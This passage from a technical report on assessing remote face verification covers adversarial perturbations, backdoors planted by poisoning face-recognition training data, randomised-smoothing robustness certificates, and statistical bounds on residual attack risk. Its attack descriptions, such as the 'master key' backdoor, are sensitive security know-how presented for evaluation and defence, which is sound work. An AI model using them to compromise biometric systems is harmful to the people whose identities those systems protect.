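The 2026 result in the table above is much better in this respect, as the network matched slightly more unaltered pairs after the training than before. StyleAT started from a finished matcher and kept unaltered faces in the training alongside the perturbed ones, which probably explains much of the improvement. But the rise from 99.1% to 99.5% is one pair out of 216, and a test of that size couldn't rule out a false non-match rate of 2%. The training caused no measurable loss, but a far larger test would be needed to show that it caused none at all.

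The protection is also modest. On a second dataset, at the largest permitted edit, the defended ResNet matched 35.3% of pairs and the undefended one 34.6%, a difference of one pair out of 156. Shapira and colleagues tested only evasion in digital images, so it isn't known how much their training helps against impersonation.

Training a network against one kind of change may not help against another. An older defence that trains on small patches stuck on the face made networks up to 6 points worse against BoundStyle. *FACESEC*, an earlier evaluation framework, found that attacks using computed patterns on face masks were usually more potent than others, even against adversarially trained networks. *OODFace* (2024) tested ten networks with adversarial training or input filters on ordinary image corruption and changes in appearance, and found only limited gains.

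### Whether attackers would bother

Kilany and Mahfouz call adversarial attacks the most dangerous kind because they target the deep networks that the latest face matchers are built on. That is a good reason to expect the weakness to be widespread, but it doesn't show that the weakness is of much use to criminals.

The sceptical case is that an attacker able to use an invisible perturbation usually has simpler attacks available. To impersonate a particular customer, he normally needs a picture of that customer, and to deliver the perturbation he needs a way to inject a file. With both, he can inject the picture itself, or a face swap made from it, which requires no knowledge of the matching network and will probably get a higher score. An attacker who can't inject files can still hold up a photo, which most matchers accept if no attack detector stops it. Perturbations are also fragile, as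 the experiments with face-locating software show, whereas a photo of the right person still matches very well after cropping.

However, low-effort attacks leave traces, and detectors are getting better at finding them. Kim and colleagues showed one way around the detectors. They altered their own selfies to make profile pictures that differed from the real person in obvious ways, such as gender, and registered them on a dating app with a very large user base. The real person then passed the app's live face check and received a verification badge. The attack altered the reference picture, so presentation and injection attack detectors had nothing to detect.

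This worked because the app let users supply their own reference, the same weakness that makes morphing possible.

The sceptics are probably right about most fraud against banks today. A service that accepts one in ten masks should fix that before it pays for white-box testing. Testing with perturbations deserves more priority where users provide the reference, where attackers can buy or download the same matcher, and where the service relies on a search for duplicate faces. It will also matter more as the cheaper attacks stop working. A useful experiment would be to give several teams the same budget and the same complete product, let each choose a method, and record which attacks succeed.

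### Triggers planted during training

Unlike the unintended weaknesses that all these attacks exploit, a *backdoor* is planted on purpose, usually by adding doctored examples to the training data, so that the network behaves normally until it receives a particular *trigger*. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a "master key" that Guo and colleagues built into a face verification network so that one chosen person's face matched every user. Doctoring 1% of the training data was enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time, and the network was 94% accurate on clean data. Natural-looking triggers such as a particular pair of sunglasses also work, and *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) shows that someone who edits a network's parameters directly can make it fail only for chosen people. Attack detectors can have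 backdoors too, although *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) notes that there is little research on this. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the tester would have to present the trigger by chance. Searching for triggers helps somewhat. When a network was compromised, the method of Raj, Pal and Arora in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) had the right trigger among its top five guesses 74% of the time, against 56% for brute force. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) considers tampering with training data "far from feasible", since attackers often don't know which system they face. That applies to outsiders, but in the master-key experiment the attacker was the network's own developer, so a buyer needs evidence of who trained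 the network, on what data, and who could change it afterwards.

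## Proving that small changes cannot flip a decision

Even if all of a laboratory's perturbations fail to change a decision, a better attack might succeed. Ruling this out requires a *robustness certificate*, a proof that every image in a stated set around the original gets the same decision. The set is usually a ball containing every image whose Euclidean distance from the original (the square root of the summed squared changes) is below a *certified radius*. The certificate holds against any attacker who stays inside the ball, even one who knows the whole network or uses a method not yet invented.

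*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) explains that attacks overestimate a network's robustness and proofs underestimate it. Suppose a matcher correctly refuses 1,000 pairs of strangers. If an attack reverses 300 of those refusals and a proof rules out a reversal for 450 others, then between 300 and 550 pairs are vulnerable, because neither method settles the remaining 250.

An exact method would always determine whether a small change can flip a decision, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of provably robust networks, notes that exact verification is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a very common component. In practice, it takes too long to run on large networks. Faster methods are conservative. They either prove robustness or give no answer, and no answer doesn't mean that an attack exists.

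### Averaging over noise

*Randomised smoothing* works with almost any network. It adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the network's outputs. The noise is much larger than the perturbation, so the perturbation has little effect on the average.

Let $f(x)$ be the embedding of image $x$, with length at most 1, and let $r$ be a fixed reference embedding of length 1. The noise $\varepsilon$ changes every number in the image by an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed embedding $g$ and its score $h$ are the averages over all possible noise:

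$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)],\qquad h(x)=r\cdot g(x)=\mathbb{E}[r\cdot f(x+\varepsilon)]$$

The score $r\cdot f$ of one noisy copy may jump suddenly, but it always lies between −1 and 1. With $p$ for the density of the noise, the average is

$$h(x)=\int \big(r\cdot f(z)\big)\,p(z-x)\,dz$$

Here $x$ appears only in the Gaussian density, so we can differentiate without knowing anything else about the network. In any direction $v$ of length 1, the slope is

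$$v\cdot\nabla h(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot\varepsilon)\,(r\cdot f(x+\varepsilon))\big]$$

Because $r\cdot f$ is never larger than 1 in size, the slope is at most $\mathbb{E}|v\cdot\varepsilon|/\sigma^2$. The quantity $v\cdot\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, so its average size is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Therefore

$$|h(x')-h(x)|\le\frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sigma}\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

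A limit like this on how fast an output can change is called a *Lipschitz bound*. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) proves it for the whole averaged embedding, and *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) extends it to embeddings of any limited length. No smaller constant works for every network, because a score that jumps from −1 to 1 across a flat boundary has exactly this slope at the boundary once averaged.

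### A worked certificate

With $\sigma=0.5$, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, the smoothed score can change by at most $0.798/0.5$, or about 1.6, per unit of Euclidean change in the image. If a stranger's smoothed score is 0.2 below the threshold, the certified radius is $0.2/1.6$, or about 0.125.

Spread evenly over the 37,632 values of a 112 by 112 colour image, a change of size 0.125 is $0.125/\sqrt{37{,}632}$ per value, or only about 0.16 of one grey level in 255. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so the last column below shows how many values an attacker could change by one level without leaving the ball.

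| Score below threshold by | Certified radius | Root-mean-square change, in grey levels | Values changed by one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0125 | 0.016 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.16 | 1,020 |
| 0.6 | 0.376 | 0.49 | 9,190 |

With a gap of 0.2, the certificate covers changes at most a fifth the size of the one Yang and colleagues used to impersonate half their targets on ordinary networks. To cover a one-level change in every pixel value with the same gap, the noise $\sigma$ would have to be about 3, three times the full range from black to white.

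A fraudster would start by picking a victim he resembles, and this is also where the proof is weakest. He may score only 0.02 below the threshold, in which case the certificate for his image covers only one-level changes to ten of its 37,632 values.

A tighter bound helps a little. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, cite a result that takes account of where the score lies as well as its distance from the threshold $\tau$. Rescaled to scores between −1 and 1, it gives the radius

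$$R=\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+\tau}{2}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+h}{2}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard Gaussian curve. For a score of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.6, the radius rises from 0.125 to 0.159, still only about a fifth of a grey level.

A tester can use the bound to calculate the maximum success rate of any attack within the ball. With $\sigma=0.5$ and changes of up to 0.125, only strangers whose unaltered score is above $\tau-0.2$ could get in. Suppose a smoothed matcher produced the invented scores from the first section's example. At a threshold of 0.6, none of the ten strangers gets in without an attack, but two score above 0.4 and so have no certificate at this radius. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would give all ten strangers a certificate but refuse seven of the ten genuine users.

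### Sampling error and computing time

Nobody can average over all possible noise, so the software averages over $n$ random copies, and the tester has to allow for sampling error. Because each copy's score lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, shows that with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the true score exceeds the measured one by no more than

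$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}}$$

For $\alpha=0.001$, increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces this margin from about 0.118 to 0.012. If the measured score is 0.2 below the threshold, the certified radius then grows from 0.052 to 0.118. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so a service that issued a million could expect up to 1,000 false ones.

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one image with 100,000 copies for a standard image classifier, and Wu and colleagues took about three minutes. Pautov and colleagues took under five seconds with a much smaller network. Newer processors are faster, and the work can be split across many of them, but the first two times are far above the 30 seconds envisaged in FIDO's rules for a whole transaction.

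A laboratory can calculate certificates in advance on test images, but the service still has to run the smoothed matcher on every selfie because the proof doesn't apply to the original network. A decision needs fewer copies than a certificate. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, a prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the software couldn't decide on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%.

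### Accuracy and the length of the average

Noise hides details that the network needs to tell people apart. In the 2019 experiments, where networks sorted photos into 1,000 categories, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% at $\sigma=0.25$ to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. At a radius of 0.5, the best smoothed network correctly classified and certified 49% of images. Training on noisy images reduces the loss of accuracy, and Wu and colleagues found it gave better results in every setting they compared. Later work may well have improved on these figures, but a bank would need a large test on faces before accepting any such loss.

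Averaging also shortens the embedding. If the embeddings of a selfie's noisy copies point in different directions, they partly cancel, and their average may have a length of only 0.25. Scores then shrink for genuine users too. A developer might want to rescale the average to length 1 before the comparison, as an ordinary matcher does when it calculates cosine similarity.

Rescaling the average embedding to length one breaks the simple bound. Dividing a vector of length 0.25 by its length makes it four times as long, and also magnifies sideways movements by four. A gap of 0.2 in the rescaled score would then certify only about a quarter of the radius. Close to length zero, a tiny change can turn the vector in any direction, so no single constant holds for all images. A developer could prove a different bound that accounts for the length of each average, or leave the average unscaled and choose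 a new threshold for the smaller scores. Pautov and colleagues suggest that their guarantee extends easily to cosine distance when embeddings are normalised, but the average of normalised embeddings isn't itself normalised, so that step needs its own proof.

### Building the limit into the network

Some developers avoid sampling by designing the network to have a small Lipschitz bound. They calculate how much each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, then multiply these limits to get a bound for the whole network. This bound is usually very loose for ordinary networks, so training has to keep it small. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that such methods can be ten times faster than smoothing, but work with fewer network designs and often certify smaller changes. Rescaling the final embedding causes the same difficulty for these methods.

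The proof also depends on the software that calculates it. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can produce false certificates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) adds a limit on the rounding error for every input in the ball. This reduced certified accuracy only slightly on all the models tested except those for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) addresses programming mistakes with a machine-checked proof of the certifying program itself. A laboratory that relies on certificates should ask for both protections.

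### Certificates for embeddings and faces

The two studies of smoothed embeddings used pictures of birds, shop products and everyday objects. In Pautov and colleagues' tests, the software could not reach an answer for 1.2% to 3.8% of images. Wu and colleagues lost 14% of otherwise correct retrievals to sampling error with 10,000 copies, and about 4% with 100,000. Both studies certify which stored item is nearest to the new image. A one-to-one check is simpler because it compares one score with a fixed threshold, but the published percentages don't show how well such a check would work on faces.

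In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) applied certification to ArcFace and two versions of FaceNet. They varied the image generator settings that control a face's pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses, rather than individual pixels, within limits chosen so that the person still looked the same. Under attack, ArcFace identified 84.9% of faces correctly, and the two FaceNets identified 76.9% and 71.0%. They described the share of faces certified across the permitted changes as "remarkably low".

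Pérez and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks could fool these networks. They may be right, but their certificates don't show it, because a conservative method can fail to certify a robust network. The certificates also apply to smoothed versions of the networks, while the attacks targeted the originals. The low figure therefore leaves many cases that the attacks didn't break and no one has proved safe.

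Their task was also to pick the right person out of 100,000 synthetic identities. Accuracy under attack depended on the number of identities, falling from around 85% with 5,000 to around 70% with a million, so the results don't give an error rate for a one-to-one check. The certificates cover only changes the generator can make to its own faces, not every way a real customer's glasses or pose might change.

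### What the proof adds to an assurance case

Most attacks on a face check lie outside the certified set, because a mask, a morph or an injected video of the victim differs too much from a picture of the attacker to count as a small change. An injected video of the victim would probably get a high match score, so the matcher might even accept it with a large certified radius.

Small geometric changes can also fall outside the ball that the proof covers. If neighbouring values typically differ by two grey levels, shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel produces a Euclidean change of about 1.5, which is 12 times the radius in the example. The proof also does not cover an attacker who can alter the reference, because it assumes the reference is fixed.

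The certificate has to state where in the pipeline the noise enters. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) shows that adding noise to a sound recording gives a different guarantee from adding it to features extracted from the recording, and that processing after the noise is added can change the size of a perturbation by orders of magnitude. Similarly, a certificate for a cropped face doesn't cover an attacker who changes the full picture so that the software crops it differently.

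Cullen and colleagues object that a certificate doesn't show whether an image has already been altered by an attack, or whether the decision is correct. A classifier that gives the same answer to everything would get a certificate for every image. They also warn that access to certificates can help an attacker search for adversarial images, and call the guarantees potential "security theater". The first objection is right, but a certificate can still rule out small perturbations as the reason a face check accepted an image. If the service accepts a selfie with a certified radius of 0.125, it would also have accepted every image within that distance, so a smaller perturbation can't have caused the acceptance. The person may still be an impostor.

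In an assurance case, a certificate supports a narrow claim, such as "For these pairs of strangers, no change of Euclidean size below 0.125 to the cropped probe makes version 4 of the matcher accept." No attack test can support such a claim without assumptions about the attacker's skill, budget or number of attempts. The service should report the claim together with the matcher's error rates on genuine users, and keep the certified radius for individual images private.

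At present, a bank would probably gain little by smoothing its matcher. The matcher would be less accurate and need more computing time, and it would be protected only against changes smaller than those that known attacks use. Certificates would deserve more weight if they could cover a change of at least one grey level in every pixel value, for pairs of similar-looking strangers, without causing the matcher to refuse many more genuine users.

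## From test results to residual attack risk

A robustness certificate covers only tiny changes to an image. For masks, morphs and injected videos, a bank has to rely on counts from tests, such as no successful attacks in 900 attempts. To decide whether a count is good enough, the bank needs an estimate of *residual attack risk*, the rate and harm of attacks that will still succeed after all its defences and tests.

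### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose that each attack succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ attacks all fail is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen $n$ failures can ask how large $p$ could be before so clean a result became surprising. If "surprising" means a probability below 5%, the limit is where

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

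This is the exact 95% upper bound. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which leaves

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call it very accurate for large $n$ and note that the exact bound isn't hard to compute.

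| Attacks, all failed | Rule of three | Exact 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 25 | 12% | 11.3% |
| 90 | 3.33% | 3.27% |
| 900 | 0.333% | 0.332% |

If all 900 of BixeLab's attempts on the Idemia product were attacks, the upper bound is therefore 0.33%, rather than the 0.5% given earlier for 600.

The 95% confidence level means that a product with a true rate above 0.33% would withstand all 900 attacks less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this product has a 95% chance of having a rate below 0.33%, because that chance also depends on how common products with higher rates were to begin with. At the 80% level that FIDO uses for false accepts, the multiplier is 1.61 instead of 3, so the same clean result gives a bound about half as large.

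If $k$ of the $n$ attacks succeeded, the exact bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer successes would have a probability of 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

Under the FIDO Alliance's stricter limit of 7%, a product passes if at most 10 of 150 attacks with each species succeed. Ten successes are 6.7% of 150, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 11%. A product with a true rate of 7% for some species would pass on that species about half the time. FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limit to avoid failing by chance, and that expectation is probably right. But a buyer who knows only that a product passed can't tell how far below the limit its true rate is.

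### Attackers choose the species

If the laboratory divided its 900 attacks equally among ten species, it would have 90 for each, and the bound for any one species would be 3.3%, ten times the overall figure.

The two bounds are consistent. If species $s$ has success rate $p_s$, the probability that all 900 attacks fail is about

$$e^{-90\,(p_1+p_2+\dots+p_{10})}$$

Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3.3% on the sum of the ten rates. They might all be 0.33%, or nine might be zero and the tenth 3.3%. The test can't distinguish these cases. In both, a randomly chosen attack from the laboratory's collection succeeds 0.33% of the time.

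Criminals who notice that one species sometimes works will use only that one, and their success rate will then be 3.3%. To get a bound of 0.33% for every species, the laboratory would need 900 failed attacks with each, or 9,000 in total.

A bank that wants a total should calculate it from the pooled data. Adding the ten bounds and concluding that the rates might total 33% would be wrong. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities that each come from the rule of three. To estimate what a selective attacker could achieve, the bank should use the bound for a single species.

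### Repeated trials on the same people

Both bounds assume independent trials, but laboratories reuse each mask many times to save money. If one volunteer's mask fails because it fits badly, it will probably fail on the next nine tries for the same reason.

The *intraclass correlation* $\rho$ measures how alike the results for one person are. It is 0 if one result says nothing about the next, and 1 if all results for a person are always the same. With $m$ trials per person, the variance of that person's number of successes consists of $m$ terms of size $p(1-p)$, one for each trial, and $m(m-1)$ terms of size $\rho\,p(1-p)$, one for each ordered pair of trials:

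$$m\,p(1-p)\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

Independent trials would give only $m\,p(1-p)$. The correlation therefore multiplies the variance by the factor in brackets, and $n$ trials carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. FIDO's tests use 15 people and 10 transactions per person, which gives 150 trials for each species. If none succeeds, the bound depends heavily on $\rho$:

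| $\rho$ | Effective trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 79 | 3.7% |
| 0.3 | 41 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 15 | 18% |

If we assume a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, a perfect score leaves a bound of about 7% rather than 2%. This correction is rough because it matches the variance of the results, not the exact probability of seeing no successes. The beta-binomial, a standard model in which vulnerability varies smoothly from person to person, gives about 4.6% for the same $\rho$. If a minority of people are quite vulnerable and everyone else is immune, the bound is over 6%.

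A test in which no attack succeeds can't be used to estimate $\rho$, because every result is the same. The laboratory has to take a value from an earlier test in which some attacks succeeded, or avoid repeat trials by recruiting more people. With 150 people and one trial each, the bound would be 2% without any correction for repeats. But the laboratory would have to make 150 masks instead of 15, so it has a reason to prefer repeats. Shared testers, phones and batches of material can also make results alike, and recruiting more people doesn't remove those correlations.

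For false accepts, the FIDO Alliance accounts for repeated comparisons involving the same people with a *bootstrap*. The laboratory draws people at random from its list, allowing the same person to come up more than once, then draws from their comparisons and transactions in the same way and recalculates the error rate. It does this at least 1,000 times. Because each draw starts with people, the spread of the resulting rates reflects differences between them. But if the test had no errors, no resample has any either, so the bootstrap would give an upper bound of zero. FIDO's rules then switch to the rule of three and count 100 people as 4,950 comparisons. Each person takes part in 99 of those comparisons, so they aren't independent if some faces match unusually many others.

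### From a rate to frauds per day

A success rate alone doesn't tell a bank how many frauds to expect. Let $V$ be the number of checks a day, $a$ the share of them that are attacks, $k$ the number of tries the service allows and $L$ the average loss from an accepted attack. If the tries are independent, the expected loss per day is

$$H=V\times a\times\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]\times L$$

If 0.1% of a service's million daily checks are attacks, it faces 1,000 attacks a day. If each attack gets one try and 0.33% of tries succeed, the service accepts about 3 attacks a day. FIDO's rules for remote face verification allow up to five transactions. With five independent tries, each attack has a 1.6% chance of success, and the service accepts about 16 a day. If every retry had the same outcome as the first try, the number would stay at about 3, so the true figure probably lies between 3 and 16.

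These numbers come from an upper bound, so they are pessimistic estimates, not forecasts. If we consider every success rate equally likely before the test, the expected rate after 900 failed attacks is about $1/902$, or 0.11%. That means about one accepted attack a day if each attack gets a single try. This average is more useful than the bound for budgeting, but a bank deciding whether it could survive a bad year should also look at the bound.

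The attack share matters more than any of these factors, so the next table varies it for the same service. The third column uses the favourable assumptions (0.33%, one try), and the last column uses the unfavourable ones (3.3% for the worst species, five independent tries).

| Attack share | Attacks a day | Accepted, favourable | Accepted, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.3 | 16 |
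| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3 | 155 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 33 | 1,550 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 165 | 7,750 |

More testing can narrow the gap between the last two columns, but the bank can't use it to determine which row applies. The number of frauds increases 500-fold from the top row to the bottom.

These shares are assumed rather than measured. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) gives a banking example in which fraudsters, including those who just try their own voice, make 1% of all requests. The same researchers say the share in such calculations is subjective and the real frequency is unknown. The 5% is a convention in voice research. The market forecast mentioned earlier, of one attack for every 13 checks, would give an even higher share.

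A bank might hope to estimate the share from its own alarms. If $R$ is the share of all checks that its attack detector flags, then

$$R=a\,(1-\text{APCER})+(1-a)\,\text{BPCER}$$

and therefore

$$a=\frac{R-\text{BPCER}}{1-\text{APCER}-\text{BPCER}}$$

Suppose the detector flags 1.1% of checks and its BPCER is 1%. If the APCER is small, the estimated attack share is about 0.1%. If the BPCER is actually 1.05%, the estimate halves, and at 1.1% it falls to zero. A laboratory that tests 300 genuine transactions can't measure the BPCER nearly that precisely. The formula also needs an APCER for the attacks the bank actually receives, and successful attacks may stay hidden until a victim complains. Investigators could get a better estimate by examining a random sample of both flagged and accepted checks, but at an attack share of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain one attack on average.

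The attack share isn't fixed either, because criminals go where attacks work. If someone publishes a method that defeats this bank's verification, both the success rate and the number of attacks rise, so multiplying last year's share by the new success rate will underestimate the harm.

### One cost for the matcher and the attack detector

The calculation so far leaves out honest customers. A bank could prevent all fraud by refusing everyone, so it has to weigh accepted attacks against refusals of honest customers. RIAPAR weights the two equally. Voice researchers have a better measure, the *tandem detection cost function* (t-DCF), from the 2018 paper *t-DCF*. It applies to any biometric system in which an attack detector screens samples before they reach the matcher.

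Kinnunen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of people who make a claim: genuine users, zero-effort impostors and attackers. Let $\pi_g$, $\pi_z$ and $\pi_a$ be their assumed shares, which add up to 1. Let $C_g$ be the cost of refusing a genuine user, and $C_z$ and $C_a$ the costs of accepting an impostor and an attacker. The detector has error rates BPCER and APCER, and the matcher has FNMR and FMR. $S$ is the share of attacks that the matcher would accept. The average cost of a check is then

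$$\begin{aligned}\text{t-DCF}={}&C_g\,\pi_g\,\big[\text{BPCER}+(1-\text{BPCER})\,\text{FNMR}\big]\\&+C_z\,\pi_z\,(1-\text{BPCER})\,\text{FMR}\\&+C_a\,\pi_a\,\text{APCER}\times S\end{aligned}$$

In the first line, a genuine user is rejected if the detector refuses them, or if the detector accepts them and the matcher refuses them. In the second, a zero-effort impostor must pass both the detector and the matcher to get in. The detector gives no special protection here, because the impostor presents their own real biometric sample. In the third, an attack must also pass both to succeed.

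A hypothetical matcher has an FNMR of 1%, an FMR of 0.1% and $S=90\%$, and the detector has two possible settings. As in the ASVspoof 2019 voice benchmark, a wrong acceptance counts ten times as much as a wrong refusal, and 0.95% of checks come from zero-effort impostors.

| | Strict setting | Lax setting |
|---|---|---|
| BPCER | 4% | 1% |
| APCER | 1% | 10% |
| t-DCF if 5% of checks are attacks | 0.051 | 0.064 |
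| t-DCF if 0.1% are attacks | 0.049 | 0.021 |

The strict setting costs less than the lax one if 5% of checks are attacks, but more than twice as much if only 0.1% are. The two cost the same at about 3.5%. If a fraud cost a thousand times as much as a refusal, which seems more realistic for a bank account, this break-even point would be about 0.04%. So the bank needs to know the attack share even to choose a threshold, although a rough value may be enough if it is far from the break-even point.

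Researchers usually divide the result by the cost of accepting everybody or the cost of refusing everybody, whichever is lower. With 5% attacks, accepting everybody has the lower cost, 0.595, so the strict setting scores 0.086. A score above 1 would mean the bank would be better off without the system.

*Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), a study of detectors for synthetic speech, reports the *minimum* t-DCF, as is usual. This is the cost at the best possible threshold, which can only be found by knowing which samples are attacks. A bank has to fix its threshold in advance and will generally do worse. The study also keeps the 2019 costs and the 5% attack share so that readers can compare its results with older ones. That is sensible for ranking detectors, but the score doesn't estimate any bank's losses.

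The formula also multiplies APCER by $S$, which is correct only if the detector's errors and the matcher's errors are independent. A high-quality copy of a face or voice may well be more likely to fool both, so it is safer to use the IAPAR, which is measured on complete transactions.

A newer version, the a-DCF, also avoids the assumption of independence. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) explains that the a-DCF works for any system that produces a single final score, whatever its internal design. It uses the measured error rates of the whole system instead of products of error rates, but it keeps the assumed shares. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) again sets the share of attacks at 5%, because the benchmark does.

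Neither formula separates attack species, so a bank should calculate the cost once for each species, as if all attackers used that species, and take the highest result.

### Rating the effort an attack needs

The *Common Criteria*, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, offer an alternative that does not require an attack share. Evaluators look for attacks that work and give each one a difficulty rating, called its *attack potential*. A product passes at a given level if no attack rated at or below that level succeeds.

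ISO/IEC 19989, *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), supplements the framework's general criteria because biometric recognition and presentation attack detection need their own methods. Its principles come from another standard, which ISO/IEC revised as *General principles, requirements and guidance for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2025).

The part of ISO/IEC 19989 on presentation attacks separates statistical functional testing, with minimum test sizes and maximum error rates, from vulnerability assessment, in which evaluators vary the attack objects and rate what they find. Five worked examples in the standard's annex show how to calculate attack potential. They include two on fingerprint systems with attack detection, one on a 3D face system that limits the number of tries, and one on a wolf attack, which a laboratory would miss if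 it tested only masks and screens.

The factors are much the same across such schemes. FIDO Alliance cites a list from a European research project called BEAT, which matches the seven criteria for rating injection attacks except that it leaves out supervision. ISO/IEC's working draft on injection attacks, which adapts a rating method for smartcards, gives these points for time and expertise:

| | Points for finding the attack | Points for repeating it |
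|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| Under 7 days | 3 | 6 |
| Under 25 days | 6 | 8 |
| Over 25 days | 10 | 10 |
| Layperson | 0 | 0 |
| Proficient person | 2 | 2 |
| Expert | 5 | 4 |
| Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |

For times up to 25 days, the second column gives more points than the first. This makes sense because an attacker develops the attack once but has to spend the repeat time on every victim. An attack that takes a day per victim is hard to use against thousands of people.

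Ranking attacks by success rate alone can be misleading because the rate doesn't reflect how hard an attack is to carry out, which attack potential takes into account. An attack that needs three specialists and confidential design documents might succeed 100% of the time, yet few criminals could use it. A printed photo might succeed only 2% of the time, but anybody can try it.

However, the points aren't probabilities. An attack with 20 points isn't half as likely as one with 10, and nobody has published data for converting a total into a number of attempts per year. The draft counts an attack as a vulnerability after one success and one repetition, so an attack that works every time can get the same rating as one that works one time in 20. To calculate a loss from a rating, a bank would also need a success rate and a guess about how many people would attempt the attack.

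An attack's rating can also fall. The hypothetical attack rated at 18 points earlier took an expert 20 days to develop. If the expert published a tool that a layperson could set up in less than a day and use in less than an hour with ordinary equipment, the same attack would score 1. ISO/IEC's working draft notes that an attack's level can change over time, and FIDO expects to revise its levels as knowledge spreads. In 2023, FIDO added deepfake videos shown on a screen to its two easier levels because cheap tools could already animate a single photo.

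FIDO uses attack potential to decide what to test. Its laboratories use six species from Level A, which a layperson can prepare within a day, and eight from Level B, which take some skill and up to a week to prepare. The required tests exclude Level C, which includes silicone masks and the more sophisticated deepfakes. A FIDO certificate is therefore no evidence that a product detects silicone masks, however good its results on the 14 species tested.

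### Attacks that nobody has tried

Neither approach measures an attack that didn't exist when the laboratory ran its test. The rule of three can at least show how little a few species reveal about the next one. Treat each species as a single trial, and assume that future species will come at random from the same pool as those in the laboratory. If none of ten species worked, the 95% upper bound on the share of species that work is

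$$1-0.05^{1/10}\approx26\%$$

If a laboratory tests 15 randomly chosen attack species and none succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of all species that would succeed is 18%. Making more attacks with each species barely changes this bound. A total of 900 attacks with ten species gives better evidence about those ten than fewer attacks would, but hardly better evidence about an eleventh. To bring the bound down to 1%, the laboratory would need to test 299 species without a success.

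Even these bounds are optimistic, because attackers don't draw new species at random. They keep changing a method until it works, and they can test it against the deployed product. A laboratory could imitate this by spending part of its time designing new variations against the particular product, and ISO/IEC 19989 provides for such variations in its vulnerability assessment. This is the main advantage of the Common Criteria approach for unknown attacks. It assesses what an attacker with certain skills and resources could do, whereas an error rate describes results for a list of objects. But evaluators can still rate only the attacks that they or others have thought of.

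A bank can include new attacks in its estimate of harm by making explicit assumptions about them. If all 1,000 daily attackers in the earlier example switched to a new method that works half the time, and the bank took 14 days to notice and fix the problem, it would accept about 7,000 attacks. At the tested rate of about 3 a day, it would take nearly six years to accept that many.

If a breakthrough of that size happened even once every few years, the bank would lose more to it than to all the known species together. Reducing the tested success rate from 0.33% to 0.1% would then save the bank less than cutting its response time from 14 days to seven. Nobody publishes how often such breakthroughs happen either, so the bank should repeat the calculation with several assumed frequencies and see whether its decision changes.

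## Measuring how doubtful a single comparison is

An estimate of residual risk applies to a million checks taken together, but the software decides about one selfie at a time. If the software could also measure how likely each decision is to be wrong, the service could ask people with doubtful results for another photo or a different proof of identity.

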